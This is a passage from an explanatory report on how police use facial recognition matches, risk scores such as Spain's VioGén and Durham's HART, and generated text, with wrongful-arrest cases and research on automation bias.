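In the burglary case, a retrospective search begins when the detective takes a still from the doorbell footage. This still is the *probe image*, and a poor one makes every later step less reliable. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The responding officer photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy of the security footage, according to a lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The face in his pictures was blurred, partly in shadow and at an angle.

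A national search in the UK covers around 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, which measures how alike the two faces are. The score is not the probability that the faces belong to the same person, which also depends on how many other people look similar and whether the right person is in the database. In the Florida case, a police report described the software as 93 per cent confident that the suspect was Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away.

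The software then discards every photograph that scores below a threshold and ranks the rest in a candidate list. In a large database, some innocent people will score above even a strict threshold. If one in a million photographs of innocent people did so, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 19 innocent candidates, whether or not the burglar was also on the list.

An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and either rejects them all or reports one to the detective. The lead-only rule applies from this point until the arrest. The detective may investigate the man, but she needs corroboration before she asks a patrol to arrest him.

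An officer usually has ways to get evidence that can check a facial recognition match. According to Dillon's lawsuit, the man in the McDonald's was collecting food ordered in advance, so he probably had an online account with a name and a payment card. The lawsuit alleges that police never asked for those records. Police could also have sought a warrant for Dillon's phone location, which would have shown whether he was in the town that night.

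### What the examiner sees

The examiner is the first person who can stop a wrong match, but comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites studies in which professional examiners made mistakes in about 30 per cent of simulated searches, even with better images than police usually have. Many people who run searches aren't professional examiners. The paper also cites a US government report that found only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it.

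Knowing the software's result can also change how similar two faces look. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 paid volunteers judged whether each of 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another person. The labels were unrelated to the truth, because each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the other label for the rest.

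| Label on the pair | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels hardly affected the volunteers' overall accuracy, but they changed which mistakes they made. After reading "same person", volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance as a match. This is a particular problem in a police search, because the examiner sees only faces that the software has already selected as similar, so the software's influence nearly always favours accepting a match.

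The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. A second examiner who knows that a colleague has accepted the match may therefore be as biased as one who knows the software's result.

Telling examiners to ignore the software's verdict may not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels even when told to disregard them. A force that prints "investigative lead only" on a report shouldn't assume that the warning will change how people read it.

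Stewart and Kukucka tested something closer to a police search. They showed 149 members of the public a probe image from a real investigation and three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with the top score as more similar to the offender (4.21) than the candidates with the middle (3.58) and lowest (3.20) scores. But the scores didn't affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, about a third chose each candidate.

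In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Just over half of the participants who picked someone chose the man described as having committed similar crimes before, while 23 per cent chose the one described as having served in the military. This matters because a custody database consists of people police have arrested, so an examiner may always have some reason to think a candidate is the type to commit the crime.

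These participants weren't trained examiners, and most failed a simple attention test. The first task used only white faces and the second only black faces, so race might explain why the biographical details affected people's choices but the scores didn't. Both experiments are better evidence that such information can influence a comparison than of how much it influences professionals.

One remedy would be to shuffle the candidates, hide their scores and criminal records, and reveal the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. Hiding the scores permanently would waste information, since modern software is often much better than the average person at matching faces, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. People who check the software's decisions don't necessarily add much. Carragher (2022) found that they often failed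 to correct a system's errors, even when it erred only on the pairs of faces that humans found easiest, and that they overruled many of its correct decisions.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding people who can't be guilty to the candidate list, such as someone who died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of them has made a mistake, so the force could use these picks to measure how often its examiners accept a wrong candidate.

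### The line-up problem

Suppose the examiner gives the detective a man's name, and the detective puts the man's photograph in a line-up with five others. The victim, who saw the burglar at her back door, picks him. The detective now seems to have two pieces of evidence, the facial recognition match and the victim's identification.

But the man is in the line-up only because software found that he resembles the burglar. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to look more like the man the victim remembers than anyone else there does. Although she relies on her own memory, her choice is *dependent corroboration*, evidence that appears to be separate from the match but partly repeats it.

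An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose the man is 25 per cent likely to be the burglar before the line-up, and a witness would pick the real burglar 60 per cent of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the burglar than the other five men did, she might pick him 10 per cent of the time. Her choice would then be six times as likely if the man was guilty as if he was innocent, and would raise the probability of his guilt from 25 to 67 per cent. If software had chosen the innocent suspect for his resemblance to the burglar, she might pick him 40 per cent of the time. The ratio would then fall from six to one and a half, and her choice would raise the probability to only 33 per cent.

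Police obtained a warrant to arrest Dillon using the match and a line-up in which a restaurant employee picked his photograph, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). The evidence that didn't depend on the match suggested they had the wrong man. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away. Number plate readers had no record of his car near the scene. A detective testing the match would have treated both facts as reasons for doubt, even though Dillon could have travelled in a different car.

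Dillon's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the officer left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work. He sued in June 2026, and no court has yet ruled on his account of the investigation.

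### The Detroit settlement

Detroit now has unusually detailed rules against this kind of line-up because of Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face match. His lawsuit claimed that a detective had misled a magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. The city had no policy on facial recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In June 2024 it agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*), but did not admit liability.

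The new procedures are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Officers may request a search only when investigating a home invasion or a serious violent crime, so they can no longer request one for shoplifting. The unit that runs searches must reject an unsuitable probe image. If an examiner finds a candidate, another examiner and a supervisor must also sign off.

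The policy says that the examiner must "corroborate" the lead with these colleagues. Their agreement may catch a careless mistake, but it isn't independent evidence because all three people are looking at the same two faces. The more important protections come afterwards:

- Before a photographic line-up, a supervisor must ensure that reliable, independent evidence already connects the suspect with the crime. The match doesn't count.
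- Only someone who saw the offender in person may view the line-up. A shop manager who had just watched the footage would be repeating the examiner's comparison.
- The line-up may not include an image that came from the face search. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photographs one at a time without mentioning facial recognition.
- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a match and a line-up together. They need further independent evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.
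- Officers must attach the search report to any warrant request, including the original probe image and a description of anything that makes it unreliable.

According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every wrongful arrest linked to the technology in Detroit resulted from a line-up based solely on a match. The ACLU represented Williams, but Detroit's agreement to such specific limits suggests that the city also saw a problem with its line-ups.

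Violating the rules counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. Detroit also had to audit arrests that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the settlement and the city may not propose weakening these protections.

The policy's weakness is that it doesn't specify how strong the independent evidence must be. Its examples range from DNA to "establishment of a timeline". A commander could approve an arrest based on a match and a vague fact about the suspect's movements, much as a detective elsewhere might support a match by writing "lives nearby". At least the commander would have to sign a form listing the evidence, which someone else could inspect later.

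### Arrests in spite of the rule

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that other American police had standards and ignored them. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation (2025), 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without other evidence. In most of these cases, police hadn't checked basic facts such as alibis. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that police relied on problematic witness statements in six cases. These figures show that the failure is widespread, but not what proportion of matches lead to it.

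At the time, the Post knew of eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. By September 2026 the number was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, according to Nate Freed-Wessler, an ACLU lawyer quoted in the same article.

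A Kentucky case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, shows how the warning attached to a match can disappear before a judge sees the evidence. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through recognition software, which returned a custody photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Kilmer's signed complaint described finding the photograph with investigative tools and comparing it with the video. His department's policy did not allow a match to establish probable cause without further investigation.

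Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case that May after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska. He sued, and in November 2026 federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Meredith wrote that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He saw good reason to think no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

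The ruling is important because Kilmer said he had compared the images himself, and the judge still treated the AI's conclusion as uncorroborated. On this view, an officer can't corroborate a match just by looking at it again. But the ruling came at an early stage, when the judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win.

In 2025, police in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota, were both investigating a woman who used stolen identities to steal from banks. Facial recognition software matched her to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. A lawsuit against the city of Fargo claims that West Fargo police declined to seek charges because they had no corroboration, but that a Fargo detective presented the match as a positive identification and obtained a warrant. Lipps was in jail from July until late December, when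 prosecutors dismissed the charges. If this account is right, the Fargo detective let the match replace a judgment that West Fargo police still made for themselves. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation.

Lipps's lawsuit also alleges that police searched with the photograph on a fake identity card instead of an image from the surveillance footage. That would be a mistake even if the software worked perfectly, because a fraudster can put someone else's face on a card.

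In a similar case in Jacksonville, Florida, an undercover officer posing as a child online received sexual messages and photographs of a man. Facial recognition correctly identified the man in the photographs, but The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that the sender had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. Police arrested the man, and a court order kept him from living with his children until prosecutors dropped the case. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the arrest, because police hadn't checked whether the man in the photographs had sent them.

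### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The best-documented recent British case closely resembles the burglary example. Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at home in Southampton on 8 January 2026 when police arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He said he had never been there. Thames Valley Police had matched the burglar's image with Choudhury's custody photograph and asked Hampshire Police to arrest him. Police held him for almost ten hours.

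Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson told Wilding and Booth that the arrest was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment", made after the match. The force's defence therefore relies on the fact that there was a human in the loop.

Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they had known he wasn't the suspect once they compared the footage with his picture. If so, a careful comparison could have prevented the arrest. In fairness, the first officers hadn't met him and had only a photograph more than four years old, but that was a reason to look for other evidence, which their visual check didn't provide.

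Several things should have prompted further inquiry. Choudhury had no convictions, and police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. He also offered evidence that he had attended work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Mike Neville told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has around 40 officers trained as super-recognisers, and that nobody consulted them. They might well have rejected the match, but they would still have been judging the same face. A call to Choudhury's employer could have provided independent evidence.

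The software may have made this error more likely. In tests for the Home Office, published a month before the arrest, the national system at certain settings produced false positives for 4 per cent of Asian faces and 0.04 per cent of white ones. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. But an officer also told him the organisation didn't need to treat the case as a lesson, because a strategic review of facial recognition was already under way.

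Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data-protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The false imprisonment claim may be difficult because the threshold for reasonable suspicion is low. Under *Wimblett*, much could also depend on whether Thames Valley's request left the Hampshire officers any room for judgment. Police have taken a second custody photograph of Choudhury, and he worries it will lead to more wrong matches.

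### Seconds to assess a live alert

In a retrospective search, police know about a crime and need to find out who committed it. With an alert from live facial recognition, they usually already have a reason to look for the person on the watchlist, and need to find out whether the passer-by is that person. A driving licence can help to establish this, although it couldn't show who committed a burglary. An officer on the street may therefore be able to corroborate a live alert quite quickly, as long as they stop to do it.

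The officer has little time to assess the alert before acting on it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people matching faces relied more on software when they were under time pressure. Howard and colleagues likewise expect hurried reviewers to catch fewer false matches. This is another reason for the officer to ask a question before deciding on an arrest.

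Police scan so many faces that even accurate software can produce more false alerts than arrests. Thames Valley Police's live cameras had captured around 100,000 faces by early 2026 and led to six arrests. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, it would have produced about ten false alerts. The real rate depends on the match threshold. The Metropolitan Police's 1,300 arrests are hard to judge without knowing how many people its officers stopped by mistake.

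Daragh Murray evaluated six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct, according to the New Statesman. Those results may be a poor guide to the current software's accuracy. But Essex Police recently paused its live facial recognition after finding a problem with the algorithm, so forces still need to test the systems they use. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on facial recognition, says the force's deployments have strict controls and independent oversight.

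Legislation is still unsettled. The UK government finished a consultation on facial recognition in February 2026, and the Home Office said new laws would allow police to use it "with greater confidence and more often". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, feared the Crime and Policing Bill would not contain enough detail on oversight. He also warned against rules that cover police systems but not those run by shops and other private organisations, because police act on results from those systems too.

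An arrest in Reno, Nevada, illustrates his second concern. In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger showed the police officer several identity documents with a different name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer called his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could confirm Killinger's identity, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

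The officer had more than a few seconds to decide, and the documents gave him good independent evidence that the alert was wrong. He trusted the match and suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state licensing office. In January 2026 he testified that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration, and that he'd had none. The Reno police had no policy on the technology, and the lawsuit alleges that their officers have made thousands of arrests this way.

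## Risk scores and triage: when a recommendation becomes the default

An officer can check a face match against a driving licence or an alibi, but a risk score is harder to check because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. If software rates a woman as unlikely to be attacked again, neither the officer nor the sergeant can look up whether that is true. The rating may then determine how much protection she gets, simply because nobody has a definite reason to change it.

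### How a score settles a case

A force can tell its staff that every score is advisory and still make accepting a score much easier than departing from it. Suppose software in a control room grades incoming reports by urgency, and operators may change any grade if they write down why. An operator handles 40 reports in a shift and disagrees with ten of the grades. If each explanation takes five minutes, she will spend 50 minutes writing while other callers wait. Accepting all ten grades takes a few clicks. Some people will make the extra effort, as the Allegheny call workers did when they asked supervisors for permission to depart from the tool, but a force that depends on this needs unusually determined staff.

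The grade may also control resources. If the force sends a car within the hour to every "high" report, an operator who raises a grade to "high" is requesting a car that another caller might need. She may have to defend that request to a dispatcher with no cars left. She doesn't have to make a request if she leaves the grade at "low".

The force is also less likely to discover that a grade is too low, because no officer attends, and it may hear nothing more about the report unless the caller rings back or somebody gets hurt.

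### VioGén: from 35 answers to a level of protection

Spain's VioGén system links a risk score to police protection more closely than most tools do. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had recorded more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current protocol.

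An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence and fills in a form. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version of the form introduced in 2019, which had 35 indicators. They included whether the man had used a weapon, whether he had threatened suicide and whether his threats had escalated in the past six months. The software gives each indicator a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those present. In the previous version, a total above 21.886 meant medium risk, and a total above 34.715 meant high risk.

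The designers of that earlier form chose the cut-offs so that few dangerous cases would fall in the bottom grade, most serious cases would be graded medium or above, and the number of women in each grade would suit the resources available for protection. The last criterion means that a grade partly depends on police capacity. If the ministry had fewer patrols and raised the medium cut-off from about 22 to 25, a woman with a score of 23 would drop to low risk even though she was in as much danger as before.

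VioGén is simpler than many tools police now buy. The ministry says the system uses no machine learning and that its cut-offs stay fixed as it runs. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) still describes VioGén as likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, because police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

The Spanish government began using a revised system, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. Its protocol took effect in mid-2025. The software automatically assigns one of four risk levels. Each level requires its own protective measures and those of the levels below it, and officers can add more.

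| Level | Main protection | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, safety advice, and contact by telephone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview in person, and occasional checks at her home, her workplace and her children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
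| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, and intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

### The power to raise a grade

The protocol describes the final assessment as the officer's decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. But she may not lower the risk level the system assigns, and she may raise it only if she judges that the woman's protection requires it, based on signs that the form's indicators don't reflect. She can leave the level unchanged without making any such finding.

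If read literally, this rule doesn't help an officer who thinks the software has given too little weight to something already on the form. Suppose a man has choked his wife, the officer marks the violence as serious, and the system rates the risk as "low". The officer believes that choking is often followed by worse violence, but because the form already includes the severity of the violence, she would have to find another sign of danger or hope that her supervisor doesn't apply the rule literally.

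It makes sense to let officers raise a grade but not lower it, because an unnecessary increase wastes patrols, while an unjustified reduction could lead to a woman's death. But this means an officer with 20 cases can't move patrols from a woman whose score looks too high to one whose score looks too low. The officer can only add work, which the unit won't always be able to do. When officers can't provide the required protection, under the protocol they must tell whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system.

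A later reassessment can still lower the level. Officers fill in a second form at the intervals in the table, and the software grades the case again. The officers send the result to the judge and prosecutor only if the level has gone up. A judge who read that a woman was at high risk may therefore never learn that the police now treat her as medium risk.

### Women the system graded too low

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her low risk, the officers accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police had not interviewed her neighbours, who had heard her screams, and that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. A few days later, a court gave her a restraining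 order, which her husband largely ignored, according to family and friends. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first attack.

The grade can influence judges as well as police, because officers send it to the court with the completed form, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked for a restraining order the day after VioGén had graded her risk as negligible. Although she had a swollen black eye, the judge refused, citing the grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

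Judges are supposed to be a check on the police assessment. In Escarraman's case, the judge relied on the police risk score, so the ruling was not an independent check. Treating it as one is the same mistake as treating a witness's choice from a line-up as independent of the face match that put the suspect there.

The New York Times reviewed reports by a Spanish judicial agency that gave the risk grades of 98 women whom partners or former partners later killed. Of these women, 55 had been graded as negligible or low risk. That is a terrible record for the families, but it doesn't show that the grades were worthless. Between 2015 and 2021, between 87 and 94 per cent of active cases were in the bottom two grades, according to Eticas. If the grades had nothing to do with danger, about 85 to 92 of the 98 women should have been in those two grades. The comparison is rough, because grades change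 over time and the reports go back to 2010, but it suggests that women with higher grades were in more danger.

The Interior Ministry adds that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed some of them. It also points out that these killings are rare. By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, about one in 3,300 of those in the system, and no questionnaire is likely to predict such rare killings reliably.

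Repeat violence of any kind is much more common, and here the old labels were misleading. About 8 per cent of women at "negligible" risk later reported further harm, as did 14 per cent of those at "low" risk. An officer who read "negligible" would hardly have guessed that it meant one woman in 12. (The true share must be higher, since some women don't report a second attack.)

The government announced an overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol abolishes the lowest grade, whose Spanish name means roughly "risk not detected", and acknowledges that some women given that grade later suffered serious attacks. Women who would have received it are now rated at least "low". The revised forms also contain new indicators, and an official quoted by Spain's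 Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) said that better calibration reduces the risk of error. Outsiders will need the new error rates to judge that claim. Renaming the bottom grade should at least make it harder for an officer or judge to read it as a finding that a woman is safe.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Critics of VioGén usually cite the figure that officers accept its grade about 95 per cent of the time. In 2024 the New York Times attributed this figure to officials without saying what period it covered. Eticas takes the same figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so the data behind it must be at least 12 years old. The officials may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one. Either way, the figure predates VioGén-2 and does not show how officers use the current system.

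The meaning of the 95 per cent figure is also unclear. Eticas mostly describes it as the share of cases in which officers keep the grade, but in one passage writes that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter the score. These are different claims. If every officer raised one grade in 20, 95 per cent of grades would stand even though every officer had changed some.

The rule against lowering grades also inflates the figure. An officer who thinks a grade is too high has to keep it, and the statistics count this as acceptance.

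### Would a good tool look the same?

One reply to the critics is that officers accept most grades because most are reasonable. A young officer meeting a victim for the first time may do better with a structured form than with his own instincts. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, told the New York Times that police had previously relied on "the experience of the policeman".

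Research on other scores gives this reply some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examined officers who supervise people convicted of US federal crimes. Nearly all their overrides raised the person's risk level and, according to the study's subtitle, the changes did not improve prediction. More overrides would therefore not necessarily make Spanish women safer.

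But the bail judges and supervision officers were predicting the conduct of people already in the justice system, often from a file that the tool had also used. A Spanish officer has just spoken to the victim, and might notice that the woman stops talking whenever her phone lights up, which isn't one of the 35 indicators. The ministry could use four kinds of data to find out whether Spanish officers make good use of such information.

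The most useful evidence would be the officer's own grade, recorded before the software displays its result. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by the New York Times, recommends this order. The ministry could require it in a random half of police stations without taking protection from anyone. If officers chose the same grade as the software in 94 per cent of cases before seeing its result, the 95 per cent acceptance rate would mostly reflect their own judgment. If they chose the same grade in only 70 per cent, about a quarter of all grades would stand only because officers had seen the software's result.

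The ministry could also look at incomplete forms, since officers can answer "not known" to any indicator. A score based on 12 unknown answers deserves less trust than one based on a full set. If officers raise the grade equally often in both cases, they probably aren't considering how the software reached it. The system already stores these answers, so this test would take very little work.

A third comparison is between officers with different workloads. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automated grade when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their work. A heavier workload doesn't make the software more accurate, so any increase in acceptance would have another cause, such as a lack of time. One police union says some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims, so the ministry could compare their decisions with those of officers who have 20.

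The last kind of data, what happened to the women afterwards, is the easiest to misread. Suppose women whose grades officers raised suffered fewer attacks than women with the same score whose grades were left unchanged. The officers might have overestimated the danger, or they might have been right and the extra patrols might have prevented attacks. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare women just below a cut-off score with women just above it. These women have nearly the same score but receive different protection, so a difference in later attacks would indicate how much the protection helps.

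The government's own evidence doesn't separate the tool from everything around it. Official figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent after 2007, but Spain was also spending more on protection and changing its laws. Most published studies of VioGén come from people who helped to build it, Eticas notes, and the ministry has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. (Eticas had offered to carry out such an audit itself, free of charge.)

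The quality of the answers matters as much as the formula. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, and more than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, right after an attack. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas found these women through a survivors' network, so they may have had worse experiences than most. Still, an officer who sees that a woman can barely follow the questions has a strong reason to distrust a low grade, however accurate the tool is on average.

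### HART: a score beside the sergeant's own forecast

Durham's HART, which sorted arrested people by their risk of reoffending, had a weaker formal link to any outcome. Its developers trained it on the force's records from 2008 to 2012, then tested it on cases from 2013 and followed those people for two years, according to the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*. HART rated people "high" if it predicted a serious offence within two years, "moderate" if it predicted a less serious one, and "low" if it predicted none. Officially, the custody officer could disagree with the rating in either direction.

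Mistakes in Durham had different consequences from those in Spain. Durham linked its rehabilitation programme to the moderate band, so a person wrongly rated high could lose the chance to avoid prosecution. The designers had accepted more errors of this kind to miss fewer dangerous people. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* criticises this as deliberate overestimation. A force may reasonably decide that overlooking a violent man is worse than overrating a harmless one. But an officer who doesn't know that the designers have already built in this caution may add her own and overestimate the suspect's risk further.

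Over two years in HART's pilot, custody officers made their own forecasts about the people they dealt with, alongside the tool's. Spain's figures lack this second forecast. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), an article in a police trade magazine, reported that the tool was slightly more accurate overall. With two forecasts for each person, researchers can find the cases where officer and tool disagreed and see which was right. If the officers were right in many of those cases, a force that trained them to defer would lose information, even though the tool was better on average.

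Durham used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials, and no longer uses it. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, a study of the lessons from the project, concludes that some decisions affect people's welfare so greatly that police should not use algorithms in them at all. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out VioGén because the stakes are so high. It would also return the decision to tired officers with too many cases and no form to prompt them, so the case for it needs evidence that officers would decide better without the tool.

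### Decisions not to act

Spanish and Durham officers at least met the people whose scores they read. A force that uses a *solvability score*, an estimate of how likely an investigation is to succeed, can close a report without anyone meeting the victim. Suppose the force in the burglary case closes every report that scores below 10 per cent. The woman didn't mention her neighbour's doorbell camera when she phoned the police, so her report scores 6 per cent. The software closes it overnight and sends her a crime number. No detective has read the report, and she doesn't know that it was scored or that mentioning the camera would have changed the score.

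Most of the safeguards in earlier sections wouldn't help her. Arrest law doesn't require police to have grounds for not acting, and a rule against arresting people solely on an output doesn't apply when nobody is arrested. The UK's rules on automated decisions may not cover the closing of her report either. She might argue that a rigid cut-off fetters the force's discretion, but she would first have to find out that the force used one.

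When police wrongly close a burglary case, the burglar benefits, so he won't complain. Someone they wrongly arrest has a custody record, a right to a solicitor and a strong reason to challenge what happened. This gives a force a misleading picture of its own tools, because complaints about wrongful arrests accumulate while wrongly closed cases leave hardly any trace.

Closing a case also produces data that appears to confirm the score. Since nobody investigates the burglary, the records show a low-scoring case that the police didn't solve. If the force later retrains the software on those records, reports like hers may score even lower. To avoid this, the force has to investigate some cases that the software would close.

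A force could check the software's estimates by having detectives investigate a random sample of the reports that the software closes. Suppose it closes 6,000 burglary reports a year and estimates that detectives could have solved 5 per cent of them, or 300. If detectives investigate a random 100 of those reports, they should solve about five. If they solve 15, the software is probably underestimating the chances badly, and the force may be abandoning around 900 solvable burglaries a year. At ten hours a case, the check would take 1,000 hours, well under a full-time detective's working year.

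The random sample would show whether the cut-off is sensible, but it wouldn't help the woman unless her report was in it. VioGén-2 better protects people at the bottom of its scale. Police must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a record. Before closing an ordinary low-risk case, they must have contacted her at least once, preferably in person, and reassessed her risk after the court has declined to order protection. The officer must also judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

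These rules work only if officers follow them. Under the previous protocol, 35 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed hadn't been told their risk level. Reopening some closed cases also still depends on a score. If police stopped following a case because the man was in prison, they generally reopen it when he comes out only if a new assessment gives medium risk or higher, unless court measures are still in force.

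A burglary unit couldn't offer a personal interview to everyone whose case it closes. But it could send them a message explaining that software helped assess the report, listing the facts the software used, and asking whether anything was missing. The woman could reply that her neighbour has a doorbell camera, which would give a detective a reason to open the file.

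## Generated text: when a draft stands in for the officer's own account

If the burglary unit sent the woman a list of the facts behind her score, she could correct them, because they came from her own report and the software only weighed them. But software that generates text can supply the facts itself. The prosecutor in her case will probably never meet the neighbour, and after reading in a generated summary that the neighbour identified the burglar, will decide whether to charge as though that had happened.

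### Why an error in text is hard to see

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and this process does not establish whether the resulting sentence is true. Engineers call a false statement produced this way a *hallucination*, and it usually reads as smoothly as a true one.

An officer who looks at a risk score or a face match knows that a machine produced it. But once somebody pastes generated text into a report beside sentences an officer typed, the sergeant who reads the report can't tell which sentences came from the officer's memory.

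A report also makes many claims at once. If a generated report has 40 sentences, each 99 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. About one report in three would then contain an error. At 99.9 per cent per sentence, about one in 25 still would. Finding a wrong sentence among 40 is harder for an officer than rejecting a single bad face match.

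A summary can be wrong without inventing anything. Suppose the neighbour said, "It could be the man who used to live at number 12, but I only saw him from the side." A summary might read, "The neighbour recognised the man as a former resident of number 12." This keeps the person and the address but leaves out her doubt, and a detective who hasn't heard the recording has no reason to ask about it.

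### The football match that never took place

The best-documented British example concerns a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, scheduled for 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group, a forum where the council, the police and others discuss event safety. On 16 October the group advised Villa not to give tickets to Maccabi supporters. The advice caused an international row, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine what the force had told the group.

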